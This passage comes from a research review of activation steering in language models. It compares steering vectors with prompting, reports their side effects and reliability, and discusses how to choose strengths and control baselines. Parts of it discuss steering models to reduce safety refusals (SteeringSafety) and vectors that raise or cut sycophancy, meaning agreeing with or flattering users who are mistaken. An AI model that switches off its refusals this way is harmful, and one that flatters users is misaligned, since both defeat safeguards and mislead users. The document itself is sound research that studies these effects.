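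Prompting also did better in broader tests by Yang and colleagues, who measured eleven side effects. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall. The table gives their results for English instructions on Gemma-2-2B, with 50 concepts and one strength per method. Each rating runs from 0 to 2, and the figures are changes from the unsteered model.

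| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

RePS raised the concept score almost three times as much as the mean difference did, while reducing relevance more and fluency less. It matched prompting on the concept score but reduced relevance over four times as much.

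Training a full adapter such as LoRA instead of a vector may add little. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a shift adapter, which adds a learned shift to the hidden states, on the 500 AxBench concepts for Gemma-2-2B. The shift adapter scored within 6% of LoRA.

### The data a trained vector needs

The mean difference also needs labelled examples, but fewer. On Gemma-2-9B, Yang and colleagues found that the mean difference and HyperSteer kept a relatively large share of their full effect with only a few examples per concept, while ReFT-r1 and the two methods from May 2026 needed more. For ordinary topics the difference hardly matters, because a language model can write the examples. AxBench quotes a price of less than $0.00006 each, so 144 cost under a cent. The difference does matter for behaviours that nobody knows how to elicit.

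Saving memory is a weak reason to use a vector instead of a prompt. Wu (2025) estimates in *On representation steering* that, in a 7-billion-parameter model with a 4,096-token context, a vector adds about 0.02% to the memory the context takes up, and a 100-token prompt adds about 2.5%. Both are small, and Wu considers vectors' resistance to prompts meant to override instructions a better reason to use them.

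### What a trained vector contains

A trained vector is just a list of numbers, whereas a mean difference comes with the texts that produced it and a sum of SAE features comes with a list of features. Most attempts to decompose finished vectors have used other kinds of vector. Mayne and colleagues worked with mean differences. They also cite Kharlapenko and colleagues, who ran vectors for tasks such as English-to-Spanish translation through an SAE. The reconstructed vectors performed far worse than the originals, so Kharlapenko and colleagues adjusted the feature weights by further optimisation. Decomposing a vector trained from the start on the model's output seems largely untried. Cheng and colleagues probably came closest in their study of refusal. They found the entries that mattered in two trained vectors, but single entries have no obvious meaning.

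Matching pursuit needs only the vector, so it would work on a trained one, but the resulting list of features might not explain the behaviour. Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors pointed in quite different directions but acted through mostly the same connections, so two vectors with the same effect could have quite different lists of features.

Training the feature weights directly makes decomposition unnecessary. *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry et al., 2026) uses BiPO's loss to train a list of weights w, one for each SAE feature. It adds the weights to the feature activations, replaces negative results with zero, decodes, and adds back the SAE's reconstruction error. A weight of −3 therefore lowers an activation of 5 to 2 and an activation of 1 to 0. Replacing negative results with zero avoids subtracting a feature from tokens where it is absent. Such subtraction may be what hurt CorrSteer's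 negative features.

On Gemma-2-2B, YaPO's loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. The task was to answer questions according to the customs of a particular country. Averaged over Brazil, Mozambique and Portugal, training on features (YaPO) scored 41.7%, far above training the vector directly (BiPO, 28.9%) but barely above the mean difference (41.0%). The unsteered model scored 24.1%. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) also trains through SAE features, but it uses UltraFeedback, a large general set of preference data, instead of examples of a single behaviour.

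YaPO's weights belong to named features, but its loss has no term that limits how many of them are nonzero. The list of features with nonzero weights is therefore easy to read only if training happens to leave it short.

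## How steady the effect is across prompts, strengths and wordings

Most of the scores compared so far are averages over many prompts, at each method's best strength. A vector with a good average can still push the output the wrong way on some prompts, stop working when someone rewords the question, or work only within a very narrow range of strengths. To check for these problems, researchers can measure the share of prompts on which the output moves the intended way, compare the effect before and after a change of wording or task, and record the range of strengths from where the behaviour appears to where the text stops being fluent.

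### Prompts that move the wrong way

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, counted the prompts on which contrastive activation addition moved Llama 2 7B Chat the wrong way. The tests covered 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one trait of an AI assistant, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each trait, Braun built a mean-difference vector from 250 question pairs at layer 13 and added it at strength 1 on 500 other questions. The outcome measure was the model's score for the answer that matches the trait minus its score for the other answer.

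Steering lowered this difference on about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets, and at 50% the vector is no better than chance at raising the difference. Steering can raise the difference on average and still lower it on many questions. For example, if the changes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, 31% of them are negative.

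While the push is small, increasing its strength doesn't change which prompts move in the wrong direction. To first order, steering with vector v at strength α changes the outcome on prompt i by αv · gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the outcome on that prompt. Doubling α therefore doubles every change without altering its sign. This approximation no longer holds for larger pushes. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 moved nearly all of them, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

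*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that on three of four tasks, the mean-difference vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour at most layers. The paper attributes much of the problem to a small part of the vector, typically 1–5% of its squared length, that lies along directions where a slight change in the vector changes the behaviour sharply.

### Signs of a steerable behaviour

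Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict which behaviours will steer well. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the mean of all the differences. In the earlier example, the pair differences (2, 3), (2, −3), (2, 1) and (2, −1) have cosines of 0.55, 0.55, 0.89 and 0.89 with their mean, so the agreement is 0.72.

The other is separability. Braun projects the hidden states of both groups onto the line through the two group means and computes

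d′ = (gap between the group means) / √(average of the two variances)

If the groups average 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4, and about 2% of each group falls on the wrong side of the midpoint if the data are normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and 31% falls on the wrong side. Across the 36 datasets, both measures had significant rank correlations with the average effect and with the share of questions that steering moved the wrong way. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that simple measures of separation also track steerability in several model families, after controlling for the main confounders. Both measures use only the activations from which the vector was built, so a researcher can compute them before steering.

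Too little training data probably did not cause the failures. For most datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500.

Better training prompts didn't help either. Braun compared seven kinds, which varied in whether they included an instruction to show the behaviour, five worked examples, or the answer letter itself. With an instruction and no answer letter, the pair differences agreed so well that ten pairs were enough for a stable vector on most datasets, but these vectors steered no better. Depending on the kind of prompt, steering moved between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way. Directional agreement helps distinguish behaviours that are easier to steer from those that are harder, but raising it for a given behaviour didn't make that behaviour easier to steer.

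The seven kinds of prompt also gave different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. The vectors still tended to succeed on the same datasets, though often on different questions within them. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to any single direction, so no choice of training prompts would yield a reliable vector for them. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model answering multiple-choice questions.

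### Vectors that follow the answer letter

A multiple-choice test can also overstate what a vector does. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, asked models to classify behaviour in context as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for instance, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. When they built the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. The vector from taboo to expected was the average difference between the hidden states just before the answer in contexts where the answer was C and those in contexts where it was A.

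They then kept the vector, layer and strength fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now means expected and C means normal, a vector that encodes the meaning should favour A, while one that encodes the letter should still favour C.

With the original letters, steering moved the gap between the two answers' log-likelihoods by 4.63 more than random vectors of the same length did. Under the five other letter assignments, the gap between the original letters still moved by 3.39 on average, while the gap between the correct meanings moved by 0.29 on average and went in the opposite direction in two of the five.

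A larger test independently varied the meanings, the identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z or 1/2/3) and the order of the rows. The identifier column below treats A, X and 1 as equivalent, and does the same for B, Y and 2 and for C, Z and 3. The figures are changes in log-likelihood gaps.

| Model | Effect on the intended meaning | Effect on the original identifier | Effect on the original row |
|---|---|---|---|
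| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

Qwen's vector was the exception, following the meaning more than the identifier. The identifier effect was also much weaker with unfamiliar identifiers. On Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers.

Gao and colleagues isolated the part of the vector responsible for the letter effect. They computed the gradients of the differences between the letters' scores on training prompts and chose the 4 to 16 directions, depending on the model, that best summarised them. The part of the vector in the space spanned by these directions had 15.4% of the squared length and kept 96.3% of the letter effect. The rest, with 84.6% of the squared length, kept 1.0% of the letter effect and had little effect on the meaning either.

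This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the best hidden states for steering come just before the model produces the behaviour, which here is a letter. When Gao and colleagues took the hidden states from the end of the scenario, before the question and options, the letter effect fell by 98.3%, but the vector had almost no other effect.

Interventional weights don't prevent this problem, because a method that measures effects on a letter's score will find components that write letters. A vector made by averaging the gradients of the letter scores had almost twice the letter effect of the mean difference when scaled to the same length.

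The vectors sometimes follow the meaning of the answers rather than their letters. On a test of logical relations between sentences, they followed the letters on three models and the meaning on Qwen. On a dataset that rates actions as bad, ok or good, they followed the meaning on average under every reassignment of the letters, though those runs used different layers and a different strength.

Randomising the letters, as Panickssery and colleagues do, is a sensible safeguard, but it may not be enough. Gao and colleagues also built a vector averaged over all six letter assignments. Neither it nor the original made the models rank the right context above the wrong one more often than random vectors did. A fixed vector pushes the chef and the engineer the same way, so it is not obvious how it could separate them.

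Multiple-choice tests can understate or overstate a vector's effect on written answers. Gao and colleagues applied Panickssery and colleagues' published vectors to Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat. Adding the sycophancy vector moved the multiple-choice score 0.48 in the wrong direction, but raised the rating of sycophancy in written answers by 1.11 on a scale from 0 to 10. The refusal vector raised the multiple-choice score substantially but did not increase written refusals. Judge models rated the written answers, and their ratings correlated at 0.93 with human ratings on 180 of them.

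### New tasks and other behaviours

Subbiah and colleagues tuned a vector for each of 36 writing styles on short questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking, then used the vectors for summaries and emails. Many styles came out weaker, particularly in summaries. On both models, second-person narration and section headers transferred badly, while the tweet style became stronger. The judge and the rating scale also changed with the task, so part of each gap could come from the scoring.

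Even on the original kind of question, results depended on the style. Bullet points, formal tone and step-by-step structure were among the easiest styles to steer toward on both models, while rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences were among the hardest. Subbiah and colleagues point out that the easier styles affect the whole text, whereas rhyme mostly affects the ends of lines.

Similarity between vectors poorly predicts whether a vector will transfer to another prompt template. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 4,032 transfers of function vectors between templates, across 12 tasks and six models. The correlation between cosine similarity and transfer success was between −0.20 and 0.13.

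Carrying information from one conversation to another is a harder case. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, stored the change that a conversation caused in late-layer hidden states and added it back in a later conversation on the same subject. Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters used a stored fact cleanly at most 15% of the time, compared with 96–98% when the fact was in the prompt. Preferences transferred better, but only within a narrow range of steering strengths. Unless Jumle subtracted the opposite preference, the model recalled a stored dislike as a like, presumably because the vector kept the topic but not the attitude.

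A vector can also transfer too widely and change behaviours it was not meant to affect. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce refusal, hallucination or bias, and measured changes in other behaviours on 18 datasets. It summarises the unwanted changes by their root mean square, so that increases and decreases don't cancel out. For example, changes of +10, −10, 0 and 0 percentage points give 7.1, where a plain average would give 0.

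Reasoning shifted by less than 2 points on average. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, dropped the most, by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Some of the methods tested remove a direction instead of adding one, so these figures aren't all about added vectors. The side effects depended on the combination of method, model and target, so a clean result on one model is weak evidence of a clean result on another.

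### Choosing the strength

Which of two vectors has the larger effect can depend on how researchers choose the strengths at which to compare them. Suppose one unit of vector A raises the wanted behaviour by 0.6 and one unit of vector B raises it by 0.4. For small pushes, the shift in the model's predictions on neutral text is about ½c²s, where c is the strength and s measures how sensitive those predictions are to the vector. Let s be 4 for A and 1 for B. If the effect on behaviour grows in proportion to strength, A has the larger effect when both are applied at the same strength, but B has the larger effect when both shift the predictions by the same amount, because A must then be applied at half of B's strength.

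| Rule | Strength of A | Strength of B | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strength | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Same shift on neutral text (0.08) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

A wins under one rule and B under the other, although neither vector has changed. The rules in use differ in what they hold equal:

- **One set of values for every vector.** *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which looks for features that fine-tuning has changed, steers with each feature at the same 11 strengths from −200 to 200. This equalises the length of the push and nothing else.
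- **A multiple of the typical hidden state.** *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) scales each vector to length 1, then multiplies it by the median length of the hidden states at that layer. This makes strengths easier to compare between layers and models, whose hidden states can differ greatly in size.
- **One value per feature.** *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) multiplies each feature's direction by the largest activation recorded for it, so that a strength of 1 matches the feature's natural maximum. A feature with one freak activation gets a very strong push.
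- **A fixed rise in loss.** Chalnev and colleagues raise the strength until the model's prediction loss goes up by 0.5.
- **A fixed shift on neutral text.** Sadeghi and Becker's side-effect budget works this way.
- **A decay over the output.** The experimenter shrinks the strength with every new token. With a factor of 0.95, less than 5% of it remains after 60 tokens, and the pushes add up to at most 20 times the starting strength. A constant push over 200 tokens adds up to 200 times. Two vectors with equal starting strengths and different decays have received very different doses.

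Setting each vector's strength so that it shifts predictions on neutral text by the same amount is the fairest of these ways to compare weighting rules, because it roughly equalises the side effects of steering. It doesn't measure harm on prompts unlike the neutral ones. Siu and colleagues use a looser version, discarding any combination of layer and strength that shifts predictions on ordinary instructions by more than 0.1 in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Dropping this filter made steering more effective against refusal and hallucination, but often more than doubled the unwanted changes. Steering only the prompts that resembled the target kept the gain on refusal with far smaller side effects, but worked badly for bias because the bias prompts were too similar to ordinary ones.

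The range of usable strengths matters as much as the best strength within it. If a behaviour appears at a strength of 2 and fluency fails at 8, the ratio between the two is 4. If fluency fails at 2.5, the ratio is 1.25, and a small change of prompt could push the vector out of the range. This ratio doesn't depend on the units of α. For each style, Subbiah and colleagues chose the layer and strength that expressed it most strongly while keeping a coherence rating of at least 75 out of 100, using only five questions. This procedure picks a point near the edge of the usable range. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) argues that layer and strength have to be chosen together, and maps the largest gain in behaviour available for a limited loss on capability tests.

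### Controls for comparing weighting rules

Random vectors show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. The usual control gives them the same length as the real vector. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, object that vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, and match the shift on neutral text instead. They steered Qwen3-14B at layer 28 with a mean-difference vector against sycophancy, which had an effect of 4.23 on the score gap between answers. They compared it with 320 random vectors of each of three kinds:

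| Random vectors | Spread of cosine with the real vector | 95th percentile of effect | Number that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Within the top eight principal components | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Mean difference with the sign of each pair flipped at random | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 |

Vectors in arbitrary directions averaged 26.5% of the real vector's effect. If the response were linear, they would average about zero, so some of the real vector's effect probably comes from a disturbance in any direction. But the direction clearly matters, because the negative of the vector had an effect of −3.90.

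A quarter of the sign-flipped vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, so they are a less strict control than they appear. These high cosines occur when the pair differences lie mostly along one line, because flipping signs then changes the vector's length and sign more than its orientation. All four sign-flipped vectors that beat the real vector had cosines above 0.8, so they were near copies of it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines next to the result.

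Their data also show that good weights are hard to tell from slightly different ones. Averaged over all the random vectors, those with a cosine near 0.3 had 73% of the real vector's effect, those near 0.5 had 85%, and those near 0.7 had 91%. If this held elsewhere, two rules could weight many features differently and still steer almost equally well, and only a large test would show which was better. The data cover one behaviour at one layer of one model.

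The number of random vectors limits how small a test's p-value can be. If the real vector beats all ten random vectors, the p-value is still 1/11, or about 0.09. A p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 random vectors, and more if the test uses several kinds of control.

Held-out prompts must not be used to make any choices, including the layer, strength and number of features. Splitting prompts individually can still leak information when some of them are closely related, so Gao and colleagues kept all the contexts for one behaviour in one setting, such as cooking on a boat, on the same side of the split. When Luo and colleagues repeated their procedure on factual claims from another dataset, the score gap moved in the intended direction on Qwen3-14B but in the opposite direction on Gemma-3-27B. Accuracy did not pass their test on any of the three models they tried.

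The held-out prompts should also include cases where the behaviour would be wrong. Luo and colleagues turned each of 64 facts into two prompts, one in which the user is mistaken and one in which the user is right. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, scoring each in two ways. Steering helped in all four cases when the user was mistaken, but hurt in three of them when the user was right. A vector that just makes the model disagree would give the same pattern, and it would pass the usual test, which includes only mistaken users.

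When gradient descent sets the weights, training needs to be repeated with several seeds. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained vectors for the same function five times with different random seeds, and the vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. A list of feature weights from a single run may therefore reflect the seed as much as the behaviour. For a mean difference, the equivalent check is to draw new training pairs, as Braun did 25 times for each sample size.
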